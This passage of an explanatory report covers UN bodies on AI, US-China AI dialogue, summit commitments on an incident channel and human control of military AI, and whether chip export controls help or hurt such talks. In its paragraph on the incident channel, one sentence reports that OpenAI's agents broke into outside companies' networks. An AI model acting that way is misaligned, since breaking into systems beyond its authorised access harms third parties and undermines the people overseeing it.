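Countries outside both groups can still take part in two UN bodies, which the General Assembly created without a vote in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They review existing research and publish an annual report, but do not recommend particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together once a year, and its co-chairs write a summary. The first two meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

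Neither body can adopt binding rules, inspect companies or restrict exports, and both deal only with non-military AI. They can give governments a common account of the risks, which could help later negotiators agree on what a rule should cover. They would also give countries without their own testing institutes a source of advice that neither the United States nor China controls.

The United States let the founding resolution pass but has opposed the UN's role since. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states approved them and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel still includes two American and two Chinese members, because the United States had no veto over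 the appointments.

The UN Security Council can make binding decisions, but a Chinese, Russian or American veto could stop any measure on AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI platform Hugging Face briefed the Council in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

Under President Biden, the United States and China agreed in November 2023 to begin formal AI talks and met in Geneva six months later, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). In November 2024, the two countries' leaders promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

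Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They signed nothing on AI there (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). Officials then prepared the first talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent due to lead the American side, according to Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026). The two sides held the talks in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington.

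The visit produced the only new AI commitments that both governments have put in writing. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, so the texts do not refer only to systems that far exceed human abilities. China's foreign ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China, in its account of the leaders' talks, also said the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

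After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

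| Promise | Where it appears | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Written statements by both governments, September | What the talks should produce |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments, September | What counts as an incident, and how fast the other side must answer |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's interview, 19 November | What the guardrails are |
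| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

China's published account of the Shenzhen meeting is more cautious. It records Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but describes no specific safety mechanism, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

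Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", which is a much narrower rule. An army that let a drone choose and attack a single truck would break the first rule but probably not the second. The first would cover much of what governments are discussing in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, while the second would leave most autonomous weapons unrestricted.

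On the day he met Xi, Trump also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle AI, IANS reports from the White House press pool. EconoTimes' *Trump Opposes ‘Globalist Regulation’ of AI at APEC Summit in China* (2026) reports that he rejected "globalist regulation". Trump can hold this position and still make a bargain with Xi, because in a two-party agreement the United States accepts only the terms it chooses, whereas in the General Assembly other governments can outvote it.

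The incident channel could be useful even if the two sides agree on little else. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital network, as OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July, officials in Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack. By calling early, American officials could explain what had happened and help both sides stop the agents. But the channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

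### Do controls give leverage or destroy trust?

Some supporters of technology controls think these controls help with such agreements. A government that withholds something China wants can offer to release it in return for a promise. Controls may also make limits on AI more attractive to China, because a country that expects to fall behind gains more when everyone slows down.

A control gives this kind of bargaining power only if the government is prepared to lift it. SIPRI reports that the Trump administration has used export controls as leverage in trade talks. But after Shenzhen, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they developed their own. Offering more H200s would therefore gain little. China might concede more for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but the pending AI Overwatch Act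 would prevent the president from offering them.

China has used its own controls to bargain, with some success. In late September 2025 the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. Ten days later China announced extraterritorial controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, each government suspended its new measure for a year, but neither side's pressure produced a rule on AI safety.

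Critics argue that controls make agreement harder. SIPRI warns that coercive controls by the United States and China erode the trust that cooperation on exports requires. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says that strategic competition may overshadow the AI dialogue unless both governments' policies match their stated aims. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but their competition over AI makes it very difficult for them to take "aggressive action together".

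Others doubt that trust is necessary. Brookings has run an unofficial AI dialogue with Tsinghua University for seven years. In a discussion Brookings published, a participant named Edelman said the dialogue was based on mutual interest, not mutual trust. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise urged the US and Chinese governments to discuss losing control of advanced AI even though they distrust each other. An older example of cooperation between rivals is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States and the Soviet Union helped found during the Cold War.

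The two governments can agree to a hotline more easily than to a pause in AI development. Neither gives up much by taking a call, and each can check a warning against its own information. A pause is far riskier because one side could gain a lead by cheating. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers "narrow, issue-specific areas", such as exchanges on how to test models, joint exercises and shared terminology. Controls may do little harm to this kind of cooperation but still make a pause impossible.

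#### The November chip rule as a test

The Shenzhen summit suggests that new controls do not always ruin the atmosphere for talks. The United States announced its rule on renting AI chips to Chinese companies on 16 November 2026, three days before the summit, and the rule took effect on the day the leaders met. Xi did not cancel the meeting or refuse to discuss AI. He met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

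If the rule had given Washington much leverage, one might have expected China to make a specific concession, but none has appeared in writing. The earlier summit, in September, produced a published dialogue and incident channel, with no major new chip rule in the days before it. That comparison slightly favours the critics of controls, but the September visit lasted three days and followed special talks on AI, while the leaders met for only about an hour in Shenzhen.

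There are other explanations for the vague result. Trump opposed strong regulation, so American reluctance may have limited the guardrails as much as Chinese resentment did. Xi had reasons to be friendly whatever he thought of the chip rule, because he wanted to preserve a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027 and to host a successful APEC meeting. Chinese officials also had only three days to prepare a response.

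Earlier controls also had mixed results. In October 2023 the United States tightened its chip rules, and the next month it agreed with China to hold AI talks. In December 2024 it tightened the rules again, and China banned mineral exports to the United States the following day. Trump took office again seven weeks later, so it is hard to tell whether the controls or the change of government delayed further AI talks. The 2023 case shows that talks do not always stop after new controls, but neither case shows how much more the two sides might have agreed on without the controls.

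Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. By then Chinese officials would have had four weeks to study the chip rule, and negotiators would have had time to draft a text of the "minimum guardrails". But the leaders would also have to settle the future of the trade truce, and China could trade a concession on AI for lower tariffs as easily as for chips.
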